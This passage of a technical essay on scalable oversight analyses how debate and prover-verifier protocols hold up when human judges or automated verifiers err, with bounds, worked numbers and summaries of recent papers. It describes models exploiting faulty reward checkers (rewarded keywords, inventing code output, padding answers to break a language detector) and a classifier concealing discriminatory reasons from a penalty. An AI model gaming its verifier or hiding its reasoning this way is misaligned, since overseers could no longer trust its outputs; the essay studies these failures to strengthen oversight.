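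Prover-estimator debate is more sensitive to errors at the leaves. The honest prover's last bet earns e₀ − δ on average instead of e₀, where e₀ is the estimator's error about the leaf question. The prover can skip the bet if it would lose money. Following this change through the earlier sum lowers the prover's guaranteed payoff to

$$\frac1{\rho^{\,d+1}}-\delta.$$

For ρ = 4 and d = 5, an error rate of 1 in 4,096 is enough to cancel the guarantee.

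If the trainers know δ, and it is the same for every leaf, they can correct for it by replacing the judge's answer O, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, with (O − δ)/(1 − 2δ). At δ = 4%, a yes counts as 1.043 and a no as −0.043, and the average over many judgments matches the correct answer. An error of 0.02 percentage points in their value of δ could still remove nearly all of the guarantee. Researchers use similar corrections when training language models with unreliable verifiers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that these corrections require the error rates, and that dealing with systematic errors also requires knowing their shape.

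### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving looks for a protocol that works without identifying where the mistakes are. He assumes only that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in some distribution, called ν here to distinguish it from the training distribution μ. Alice tries to prove a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob also chooses a rule that marks some leaf questions for rejection, up to a fraction ε of questions drawn from ν. If the human judge answers a marked question, Bob can replace the answer with any other.

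This protects against false claims. If people answer at most a fraction ε of questions incorrectly, Bob can mark exactly those questions and supply the correct answers. In the pull request example, he could mark the questions that raters would answer from the outdated page, so Alice could no longer win by relying on that page.

Bob can also abuse this power by marking questions that people answer correctly, so a true claim is safe only if its argument survives any set of changes the rule allows. Irving concludes that, if both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument robust to an ε-fraction of errors. For the pull request, she might need evidence from several sources, such as the installed package and the output of a test, so that Bob cannot overturn all of it.

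A lemma Li and colleagues use for their lower bound shows how small ε has to be. If every step of an argument has fractional block sensitivity at least ρ, and all its leaf questions are different, then under any distribution some set of leaf questions with a share of at most ρ⁻ᵈ can overturn the conclusion. Bob needs to mark only that set. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, no such argument survives an ε of 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, the limit is 12.5%. An argument can therefore tolerate a judge with many blind spots only if it is short and well supported.

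Bob's rule must cover every possible question, so it would be far too large to write down in full. Irving solves this by freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. The protocol uses Cliff to decide whether to reject each leaf question, and resets him after each one so that earlier questions cannot influence his answers. To check that he does not reject too often, the protocol runs him on random questions from ν. This needs no human answers, so the protocol could easily test a limit of 0.1% on tens of thousands of questions.

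Irving points out that Cliff may have to work out a lot in advance. Letting him decide gradually, as the debate narrows, is difficult because different branches of an argument can lead to the same leaf question. It is also unclear what the protocol guarantees when the debaters have limited computing power, since Bob can then mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues mention the related option of letting debaters block some of the questions to the human judge.

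### Which questions count?

A judge's error rate is meaningful only for a specified set of questions. Irving contrasts a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, with the distribution that trained debaters create through their choices. People might do well on the natural distribution but badly on the one debaters create. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues therefore assumes that human input is reliable over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries.

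A simple inequality connects the two. Let ν(x) be how often question x occurs naturally, and π(x) how often it occurs at the end of a debate. Suppose debaters oversample any question by at most a factor W, so that π(x) ≤ Wν(x). If E is the set of questions that people get wrong, then

$$\pi(E)=\sum_{x\in E}\pi(x)\;\le\;W\sum_{x\in E}\nu(x)\;\le\;W\varepsilon.$$

If people are wrong on 0.1% of natural questions and debaters oversample by a factor of 50, up to 5% of debates can end in a wrong judgment. At a factor of 1,000, every debate could end in one. These worst cases occur when the debaters oversample exactly the questions that people get wrong.

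Training can create this pattern even if no system intends to deceive. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that when AI research agents are trained for human approval, the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose 10% of a system's outputs contain a flaw that reviewers notice and penalise, and 0.1% contain a different flaw that they miss. At first, reviewers miss about 1% of flawed outputs, but once training has removed the flaws they notice, they miss all the flawed outputs that remain.

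Irving notes that trainers can find out which questions debates produce by running the trained debaters. Measuring judge error on those questions avoids the factor W, but the measurement goes out of date as training continues. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one.

### Choosing ε without an answer key

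In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving had wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. Dai objected that for many of the questions human judges would have to answer, there are no known correct answers to compare theirs with.

Irving replied that more resources sometimes produce more accurate answers, for example from a team of experts with plenty of time. If the trainers also know the distribution, which he said is hard, they can use these answers to estimate ε. For instance, if a panel checks 3,000 random judgments and finds no mistakes, the trainers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. The calculation treats the panel as correct, so it misses any mistake that the panel shares with the ordinary judges. This method answers Dai's objection only for questions where extra effort reveals the truth.

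His other suggestion was that trainers choose a task, such as AI safety research, raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work, and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". It gives the strongest protection that still allows useful work, which may be weaker than the protection needed. If useful work stops at ε = 0.5% and people are wrong on 1% of questions, Bob can correct at most half of their mistakes.

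Dai also doubted that many arguments would still work after Bob's rewriting. Suppose a debate is about whether a particular program ever stops running, and a perfect oracle for such questions replaces the human judge. The oracle's answers relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of its answers about all programs, so Bob can reject every one of them. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

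The same could happen with human judges if ν covers everything people are normally asked. Even the 248,832 leaf questions of a large debate would be a negligible share of the total, so Bob could rewrite them all. Measuring ε on the questions in the debate would prevent this, but the limit of ρ⁻ᵈ would still apply to stable arguments.

### Training with a faulty verifier

More evidence about imperfect judges comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a verifier (a program or another model) checks a language model's answers. The verifier's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct answers it rejects.

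Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a common training method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their simplified model, the direction of learning depends only on

$$J=1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR},$$

where FPR and FNR are the two error rates. For random errors, J is the same as the payoff gap c − s. If p is the probability of a wrong answer to a given question, κ the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then p changes over time as

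$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\kappa\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

When J is positive, p falls towards zero, provided the model sometimes gives a correct answer to begin with. When J is zero, p does not change systematically, and when J is negative, the model comes to give mostly wrong answers. In experiments on Python programming tasks, the direction of change also reversed at J = 0.

Random noise in this model affects how long training takes but not where it ends. Late in training, p is about σ₀/(κJt), where σ₀ = √(FNR(1 − FNR)). A verifier whose error rates are both 40% needs about 6.5 times as long to reach the same p as one whose rates are both 10%, and a verifier with rates of 49% needs about 67 times as long. The earlier bound of 100% for a judge with a 49% error rate was calculated for a fixed training gap, but the gap shrinks if training continues long enough.

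A high average J can also be misleading. Suppose J is 0.8 on 98% of questions and −0.8 on the other 2%. The average is 0.768, but if the model learns each question separately, it ends up wrong on all of the 2%. That 2% is the β in the earlier bound. A real network's answers to different questions affect one another, so it could be wrong on more or less than 2% of questions.

Experiments with random errors mostly support this picture. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems and reversed all the test results for a random share of the groups of answers. Reversing 20% lowered the average score by less than one percentage point, although the confidence interval allows for a loss of nearly three. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially. They drew new random errors each time a problem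 came up, and say their experiments do not model persistent blind spots. Tolerance also varies between models. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested systematic errors by building faults into an otherwise perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. The table adds to these results the probabilities, implied by each fault, that the checker accepts the best correct answer (c) and the best wrong answer (s). The accuracy figures come from Gupta and Joshi's summary, which gives 85.6% for the perfect checker.

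| Fault in the checker | c | s | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 1 | 0.2 | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 1 | 0 | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers in English | 1 | 0 | Much slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | 1 | 1 | Stalls at a lower accuracy |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 1 | 1 | Stalls at 64.3% accuracy |
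| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 1 | 1 | Falls to 0.6% accuracy |

The values of c and s explain why the initial error rate was a poor guide. Soundness limits how often the judge accepts the best wrong answer a system could give, whereas a false-positive rate averages over the wrong answers the system gives now. A checker that always accepts one word has a low false-positive rate while the model rarely uses that word, but its s is already 1. The payoff gap is then zero, and the theorems place no limit on wrong answers. If a pattern starts in 5% of outputs and ends up in all of them, training has oversampled it by a factor of 20.

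False negatives are less harmful because completeness requires only that some honest strategy succeeds. When the checker rejected English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector. If the checker had rejected every correct answer in some subject, c would have been zero there, and the models could have learned nothing from the checker in that subject.

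A payoff gap of zero does not determine how badly training will go. Egashira and colleagues found that this depended on how common the rewarded pattern was at the start and whether it tended to accompany correct answers. "Certainly" usually introduced ordinary arithmetic, but rewarding "python" taught the model to write code and then invent its output. Patterns that accompanied wrong answers caused collapse if they were common and tended to disappear if they were rare. Accepting wrong numbers on only one side of the right answer did more damage than accepting them on both sides, even though the initial false-positive rate was lower.

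They also replaced the faulty checker with the perfect one on a share λ of training steps. Correct answers then earn λ more than wrong answers containing the favoured word, so Δ rises from zero to λ. Where training had stalled, using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to restore most of the lost accuracy. With "python", the model still collapsed at one step in ten, and only using the perfect checker on every second step prevented it. Correct answers had the higher expected reward even at one step in ten, but the model did not learn to give them.

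Faults in a real test suite have done less harm so far. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same programming tasks with either a weaker or a stronger set of tests. The weaker tests accepted more wrong programs, and they accepted the same ones every time, so these errors could not average out. The errors raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and close to half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs. Yet after 400 steps, accuracy on new problems was only 0.2 points lower than with the stronger tests.

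The wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that training probably selected kinds of error the model already made rather than teaching it to exploit the tests, but makes no claim about larger models or longer training. Most of the wider evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

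## What do prover-verifier results guarantee?

Trainers can keep using a verifier after training to check every answer before anyone relies on it. Bad training then leads to more rejected answers, but not necessarily to more wrong answers being accepted. The strength of this protection depends on whether the verifier is a fixed procedure proved to be sound or another trained network.

### A fixed verifier

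*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob has read that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but he can't tell from this whether 42 is right. The paper proposes training self-proving models, which give an answer and then try to prove it correct to a verification algorithm. The algorithm asks a series of questions before accepting or rejecting the answer.

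People design the verifier's algorithm for one kind of problem and prove that an honest prover can always get a correct answer accepted. They also prove soundness at level s for every question, wrong answer and prover. The soundness guarantee does not depend on the training distribution or the training gap, so it applies equally to a model that learned badly, one trained to deceive, and a prover with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code.

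Training determines only how often the model convinces the verifier. If the verifier accepts a share P of the model's answers, and accepts any wrong answer with probability at most s, Amit and colleagues conclude that at least P − s of the answers are correct. The earlier bound from average payoff is tighter, limiting the share of wrong answers to (1 − P)/(1 − s). With P = 0.97 and s = 0.2, at most 3.75% of answers are wrong by this bound, compared with 23% by theirs. If training goes badly and P is only 0.3, as many as 87.5% of the answers could be wrong, but the verifier still rejects each wrong answer at least 80% of the time.

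One of two proposed training methods has the model imitate recorded conversations in which the verifier accepted. The other is reinforcement learning with the verifier's verdict as the reward. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which the first method can provide. The recordings may be easier to produce backwards. For example, the prime factors of p − 1 help to certify that p is prime, but finding them is hard when p is large. A trainer can instead choose the factors, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime.

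These guarantees require a verifier with proven soundness. Such a verifier is realistic for many mathematical problems, but nobody has one for checking whether a pull request meets a specification written in English.

### How many accepted answers are wrong?

Soundness limits the chance that the verifier accepts an answer if it is wrong. Bob wants to know the chance that an answer is wrong if the verifier has accepted it. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are correct before checking, and suppose the verifier accepts correct answers with probability c and wrong ones with probability s. Among accepted answers, the share of wrong ones is

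$$\frac{(1-p)\,s}{p\,c+(1-p)\,s}.$$

With c = 0.9 and s = 0.1, 1.2% of accepted answers are wrong if the model is right 90% of the time, 10% if it is right half the time, and 50% if it is right a tenth of the time. On a question the model always gets wrong, every accepted answer is wrong. The per-question guarantee therefore limits how often the verifier accepts a wrong answer, but Bob still needs some idea of the model's accuracy to interpret an acceptance.

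Amit and colleagues suggest that a user whose answer is rejected could ask the model for another, but each new attempt is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong answer. With s = 0.1, a model that never finds the right answer has a 65% chance of getting a wrong one accepted within ten attempts. The verifier can reduce this risk by checking each answer three times with fresh random choices and accepting it only if it passes every time. This lowers s to 0.001, and the chance of a false acceptance within ten attempts to 1%. An honest prover still passes every check, but a trained model that sometimes fails to prove correct answers will have more of them rejected.

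### Training the verifier too

If nobody can write down a sound verifier, developers can try to train one in a game against a prover. Soundness then has to follow from the equilibrium that training reaches instead of being assumed, so imperfect training can weaken it.

Anil and colleagues studied a game in which the prover sends one message and the verifier then decides. They assumed that a perfect verifier exists, meaning that some prover can lead it to the correct answer on every question and no prover can make it accept a false claim. They proved that a pair of strategies then makes no errors exactly when it is a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first.

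Hammond and Adam-Day showed that equilibria no longer correspond to valid proof systems if the verifier may make some soundness errors. They call a proof system valid if its completeness error ε_c and soundness error ε_s, each measured on the worst question, add up to less than 1. In their counterexample, which has only four possible inputs, neither validity nor equilibrium implies the other.

Training can produce a verifier that is not valid because it rewards average performance. Suppose a verifier can learn either of two strategies. The first errs 30% of the time on every question, so its completeness and soundness errors add up to 0.6 and it is valid. The second is perfect on 99% of questions but always accepts one false claim, which makes up the remaining 1%. Its soundness error is 1, so it is not valid, but training that minimises the average error rate will select it.

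Hammond and Adam-Day therefore designed a game that penalises the verifier for its worst error on true claims plus its worst error on false ones. They proved that a pair of strategies in this game is a valid proof system if and only if it is an approximate equilibrium led by the verifier. Their theorem leaves open how much approximation is tolerable, but the payoffs give an answer. Let L* be the smallest total error that any verifier can achieve, and let α_v and α_p be the training gaps of the verifier and the prover, measured in these worst-case payoffs. If the prover can choose its replies to true and false claims separately, then

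$$\varepsilon_c+\varepsilon_s\;\le\;L^*+\alpha_v+2\alpha_p.$$

The prover's gap counts twice, first because the best verifier would also have faced an imperfect prover, which makes the standard of comparison easier to meet, and again because the trained prover may miss the false claims that the verifier is most likely to accept. With L* = 0.1 and both gaps at 0.1, the total is at most 0.4. The system is still valid, and repetition can reduce its errors further.

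So this result does hold at an approximate equilibrium, but the gaps are hard to keep small because they are measured on the worst question. A verifier with an average error of 0.1% could be wrong every time on a question that comes up once in a thousand draws. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which minimising the average error also controls the worst one, and note that these conditions do not always hold. They also suggest adding an adversary that searches for the questions on which the verifier does worst.

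In their main experiment, GPT-4o tried to convince a verifier, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, that Python programs met their specifications. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug. The two best protocols raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% compared with training it alone. The researchers also ran each test question ten times and counted the questions on which the verifier failed every time. Most protocols did significantly better on this measure than the verifier trained alone. The researchers warn that their methods should not yet count as a guarantee of safety.

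### Separating checkable from correct

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* splits the prover into a solver, which finds an answer, and a translator, which rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a wrong one. The paper proves that the game is at a verifier-led equilibrium if and only if three conditions hold: the translator is faithful, the verifier accepts the translator's correct solutions, and no wrong solution to any problem scores above zero.

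The proof depends on exact equilibrium. A perfect classifier would have zero loss, so the verifier at equilibrium must also have zero loss, which rules out an error on any problem in the distribution. If training falls slightly short of equilibrium, errors can remain, but we can bound the share of problems they affect.

Suppose that the verifier's average loss is at most 0.01, using the standard cross-entropy loss, and that the translator is within 0.01 of its best average reward. Take the reward for a solution that fits the assigned role to be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, with a lower reward for any other solution. Now consider the problems for which some wrong solution would score at least 0.9. On each of them, one of two things happens:

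- The sneaky translator presents a wrong solution that scores at least 0.5. This costs the verifier at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so it can happen on at most 2 × 0.01/0.69 = 2.9% of problems. The factor of two is there because the sneaky role contributes only half of the average.
- The sneaky translator fails to find such a solution and forgoes at least 0.4 of reward. This can happen on at most 2 × 0.01/0.4 = 5% of problems.

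At most 7.9% of problems can therefore have a highly convincing wrong solution. The theorem's guarantee for every problem has become an average-case guarantee.

In the experiments, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and its accuracy on school mathematics was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. A prover trained to be correct and checkable at the same time reached 22.3%. The game doesn't make the solver more accurate, so even at a perfect equilibrium about 43% of its answers would have been wrong, but the verifier would have rejected them.

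### When the evidence is misleading

A verifier can also reach correct verdicts from evidence that would be useless to anyone else. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma et al., 2022) gives the example of sorting pictures into boats and islands. Merlin, the prover, shows Arthur, the verifier, only one part of each picture. If Merlin always sends a patch of sea for a boat and a patch of sky for an island, Arthur can classify every picture correctly, even though sea and sky are equally common in both kinds of picture.

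The remedy is a second prover, Morgana, who tries to make Arthur name the wrong class. For example, she can send the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur does not know which prover chose the patch and may answer "don't know". He therefore learns not to rely on sea and sky, and Merlin has to find patches that distinguish the classes.

Wäldchen and colleagues measure the quality of such a patch, or feature, by its precision. This is the probability that a randomly drawn picture containing the feature belongs to the same class as the picture Merlin took it from. Their theorem limits how far Merlin's average precision can fall below 1:

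$$1-\text{precision}\;\le\;\varepsilon_c+\frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon_s/r}{1-\varepsilon_c+\kappa\,\varepsilon_s/(r\,b)}.$$

The completeness error ε_c is how often Merlin fails to convince Arthur of the right class, and the soundness error ε_s is how often Morgana convinces him of the wrong one. Each error is measured on the class where it is larger. The class imbalance b is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller, so b is 1 when the classes are the same size.

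The relative success rate r (α in the paper) compares the two provers only on pictures that contain a feature Merlin could use to argue for a given class. For each class, the ratio is Morgana's success rate on such pictures from the other class divided by Merlin's success rate on such pictures from the class itself, and r is the lower of the two ratios. If Morgana succeeds half as often as Merlin, r is 0.5.

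The asymmetric feature correlation κ accounts for features that are bunched together in one class and spread out in the other. Suppose one class contains six pictures with a different fish in each, plus one picture with six different fruits. The other contains six pictures with one of those fruits each, plus one with all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This fails only on the two pictures with six objects, so Arthur classifies 12 of the 14 pictures correctly, and Morgana can fool him only on those two. Yet each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so every feature has a precision of only 50%, and κ is 6.

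The formula follows from three steps, which are easiest to see when b = 1. We use ε_c = 5%, ε_s = 1%, κ = 2 and r = 0.5.

1. Consider all the features that Merlin uses successfully to argue for one class. If many pictures in the other class contained one of them, Morgana would succeed often. Pictures with such a feature can therefore be at most ε_s/(r(1 − ε_c)) = 2.1% as common in the other class.
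2. An individual feature can be more evenly spread than the set as a whole, on average by up to a factor κ. This raises the ratio to 4.2%.
3. A ratio of 4.2% means that about 4.0% of the pictures with the feature belong to the wrong class. Adding the 5% of cases in which Merlin fails gives a limit of 9.0%.

Only the ratio κ/r matters, and it can make the same measured error rates look reassuring or useless:

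| κ/r | Limit on 1 − precision, with ε_c = 5% and ε_s = 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% |
| 4 | 9.0% |
| 20 | 22% |
| 200 | 73% |

A soundness error of 1% may mean that Arthur is hard to fool or that Morgana is bad at fooling him. The equilibrium bounds add a weak adversary's training gap to the result, whereas here the adversary's weakness multiplies the measured error.

Wäldchen and colleagues argue that r should be large if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's. They have no practical way to calculate κ for a complex dataset. κ is at most the number of features in a picture, but that number is enormous if any set of pixels counts as a feature. They therefore assume that κ and r are moderate constants. On pictures of handwritten digits, the resulting limit was close to the measured precision when Merlin could show many pixels, but very loose when he could show only a few.

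They also tested whether a system can hide its reasons. They trained a classifier to accept only men for a job and penalised Merlin for revealing a person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin signalled the person's sex through education for men and working hours for women. With Morgana present, he revealed it openly again. A larger penalty stopped him, but accuracy then fell to 45%, so the system could no longer discriminate.

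In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) extend the method to larger images by letting Merlin and Morgana choose concepts, such as an object's shape, instead of pixels. They acknowledge that κ and r cannot in general be estimated from data. Precision is also difficult to measure directly, because the same combination of concepts must recur in several images, which hardly ever happens with some continuous representations of concepts. They treat the theorem as motivation for their design and do not calculate the bound in their experiments.

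### A person as the verifier

Classical proofs assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop this assumption. In their setup, a person questions a language model about a claim, one check at a time. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

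Let f be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and h the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. Even if every botched check passes, a false claim passes with probability at most

$$\bar f=1-h(1-f).$$

The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/f̄, and a failed check sets it to zero. The person accepts when the score reaches 1/s, where s is the chosen limit on false acceptances.

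For a false claim, the score cannot rise on average, because each round multiplies it by 1/f̄ with probability at most f̄ and otherwise sets it to zero. An extension of Markov's inequality to whole sequences then shows that the probability of the score ever reaching 1/s is at most s. The rounds need not be independent, so the language model can adapt its replies to everything said so far, provided that f and h hold after every possible conversation.

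A true claim passes a round if the language model replies adequately, with probability at least a, and the person performs the check correctly, with probability h. If a claim must pass n rounds to be accepted, a true one is accepted with probability at least (ah)ⁿ. Adding checks therefore lowers the risk of accepting a false claim but raises the risk of rejecting a true one. In one illustration by Zhang and colleagues, reviews of 2 to 11 checks keep false acceptances below 10% and false rejections below 20%, but with a twelfth check false rejections exceed their limit.

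The running example is a conference organiser who checks randomly chosen requirements of a schedule, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. Suppose there are 100 requirements, the schedule violates one, and the organiser makes a mistake in one check out of 1,000. Then f is 0.99, and limiting false acceptances to 5% requires a schedule to pass 299 random checks. A correct schedule would pass all of them only 74% of the time, even if the language model always replies adequately. Checking all 100 requirements once would be better, because it would accept a correct schedule 90% of the time and miss the violation at most once in 1,000 reviews.

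Random checks save work when a false claim fails many of them. To check a claimed product of two large matrices, a person can multiply both sides by a random vector, and a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. If the person does this correctly 98.9% of the time and the language model replies adequately 99% of the time, five checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person who spent the same total effort multiplying the matrices directly would be correct 93.8% of the time, and so would accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. These reliability figures come from a model of human effort, and their simulations used language models in place of people.

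### The price of never accepting a false step

A learned verifier could avoid false acceptances by rejecting anything doubtful. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, calculate how many correct steps it would then have to reject while it is learning. Their verifier reads chains of reasoning and predicts where the first faulty step is, and an expert reveals the correct location after each prediction. The verifier starts with N candidate rules for judging steps, one of which judges every step correctly.

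If both kinds of mistake are acceptable, the verifier can follow the majority of the candidates that have not yet been wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with N candidates the verifier makes at most about log₂ N mistakes. A verifier that must never accept a false step has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it. In the worst case, each mistake eliminates only one candidate, so the verifier can make N − 1 mistakes. With 1,024 candidates, the limit is 1,023 mistakes instead of 10.

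Allowing a few false acceptances removes most of this cost. Balcan and colleagues show that if the verifier may accept at most k faulty steps during learning, the total number of mistakes is at most the largest m for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1}\binom{m}{i}\le N.$$

| False acceptances allowed (k) | Limit on all mistakes, N = 1,024 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 9 | 10 |

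In some cases the reduction is even larger. Suppose each candidate rule rejects a different kind of step and accepts everything else. A verifier that allows no false acceptances may reject 1,023 valid kinds of step before it identifies the faulty one. If it is allowed one false acceptance, it can accept everything until the faulty step appears, and that one mistake identifies the right rule.

The drawback is similar when the verifier learns from a fixed set of examples. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives an algorithm that accepts a chain of reasoning only if every candidate rule consistent with the training data accepts it. The algorithm never accepts a faulty chain, but the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to N, the number of candidates. Even a 100-bit rule is one of about 10³⁰ candidates. With that many, majority voting would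 make at most about 100 mistakes, but no dataset could be large enough for this algorithm's guarantee. Both results also assume that a correct rule is among the candidates. Requiring unanimity does not catch an error that every candidate misses.

Balcan and colleagues still recommend putting more weight on avoiding false acceptances, because a generator can retry a step that was wrongly rejected, but later steps build on one that was wrongly accepted. A generator that gets each step right half the time would complete a 20-step argument without error about once in a million attempts. With a perfect verifier and up to ten tries per step, it would succeed 98% of the time.

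If a verifier accepts every correct step and 1% of wrong ones, the formula for accepted answers gives an error rate of about 1% per accepted step, and 18% of completed arguments contain at least one false step. If the generator gets only one step in ten right and can retry as often as needed, the error rate rises to 8.3% per accepted step, and 82% of completed arguments contain at least one false step.

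## What does an average bound say about one question or one deployment?

Two different systems can both meet a 1% limit on wrong answers. One has a 1% chance of being wrong on every question. The other is always wrong about one topic, which makes up 1% of the questions, and right about everything else. Training rewards both equally if every wrong answer lowers the payoff by the same amount.

### From the average to most questions

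Language models usually sample their answers at random, so let p(x) be the probability that the system answers question x dishonestly. Residual dishonesty, γ, is the average of p(x) over questions drawn from μ. For any threshold t,

$$p(x)\;\ge\;t\cdot\mathbf 1[p(x)\ge t],$$

where the last factor is 1 on questions that reach the threshold and 0 on the rest. Averaging both sides gives γ ≥ t · Pr[p(x) ≥ t], and therefore

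$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[p(x)\ge t]\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{t}.$$

This is Markov's inequality. With γ = 1%, there are at most 2% of questions on which the system answers dishonestly at least half the time, and at most 10% on which it does so at least a tenth of the time. The bound γ ≤ α/Δ came from the same argument, applied to forgone payoff instead of p(x).

A system reaches the first limit if it is wrong half the time on 2% of questions and never wrong on the others. It reaches the second if it is wrong one time in ten on 10% of questions and never wrong on the others. No system with an average error rate of 1% can reach both limits, because the errors needed to reach either one already average 1%.

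The inequality also limits the error rate within any group G of questions to γ/μ(G), where μ(G) is the group's share of all questions. At γ = 1%, the error rate can reach 10% on a topic that makes up a tenth of the questions, and 100% on a topic that makes up a hundredth.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proves the group version for prediction intervals, such as a doctor's prediction that a patient's blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 points. Such predictions may be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25. A simple way to guarantee 95% within every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients is to require 99.5% overall, but this makes the intervals much wider. The paper shows that no method can do much better without assumptions about the data.

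### Knowing the variance or the tail

Markov's inequality uses only the average. If the standard deviation σ of p(x) is also known, Cantelli's inequality gives a tighter limit:

$$\Pr[p(x)\ge\gamma+s]\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}.$$

An exponential tail would be even stronger. The share of questions with p(x) ≥ t would then fall as e^(−t/γ). The table compares the three for γ = 1%.

| What is known about p(x) | Questions answered wrongly at least 1 time in 10 | Questions answered wrongly at least half the time |
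|---|---|---|
| Average of 1% | At most 10% | At most 2% |
| Also a standard deviation of 1 percentage point | At most 1.2% | At most 0.04% |
| Also an exponential tail | At most 0.005% | Practically none |

Debate training supplies only the first row. The trainers could estimate the variance by asking each question twice, because the average of p(x)² is the rate at which two independent answers are both wrong. But they would need an answer key to know which answers are wrong.

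Where correct answers are available, a method can target the variance directly. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) limits the root mean square of error rates instead of their average. If the root mean square is at most 1%, at most (0.01/0.5)² = 0.04% of cases can have an error rate of one half or more. The guarantee needs no assumptions about the shape of the data distribution, but it does not cover each input separately because its error rates are averages over similar inputs.

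Measured tails can be much heavier than exponential. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that individual queries would make a model produce a particular unwanted output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. The logarithm of the highest probabilities followed a power law in the number of queries. Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing the output, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Under this law, one in a million has at least about a 5% chance. An exponential tail fitted to the same two points would give only 0.4%.

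When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of unwanted output among 90,000 queries, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across their tests of this kind, their method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal curve fitted to all the queries. They could make these forecasts because they could recognise the unwanted output, which the supervisors of a debate cannot do.

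### A named question

None of these conversions guarantees anything about a question that someone picks out. If question x₀ makes up a share μ(x₀) of all draws, the average gives only

$$p(x_0)\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{\mu(x_0)}.$$

For a question that comes up once in a million draws, the right-hand side is 10,000 when γ = 1%. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound allows the system to answer this question wrongly every time. An exponential tail would make such questions extremely rare but would not identify them.

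If an engineer knows only that a pull request was drawn at random from μ, the risk of a wrong answer is at most 1%. If the engineer then sees that the pull request changes the encryption code, the relevant risk is the error rate for encryption code. That rate could be as high as 100% if such requests make up less than 1% of the total.

More data would not remove this difficulty. Barber and colleagues recount a proof that, when inputs vary continuously and nothing is assumed about the data, prediction intervals guaranteed for every individual must have infinite expected length at almost every point. Lee and Ren give the intuition that a new input almost never matches an earlier one exactly, so earlier outcomes provide no certain information about it. We can avoid this problem by assuming that similar inputs behave similarly, or by checking the answer itself with a verifier that is sound on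 every question. A payoff gap that holds on every question is not enough, because training limits forgone payoff only on average.

### The debate safety case

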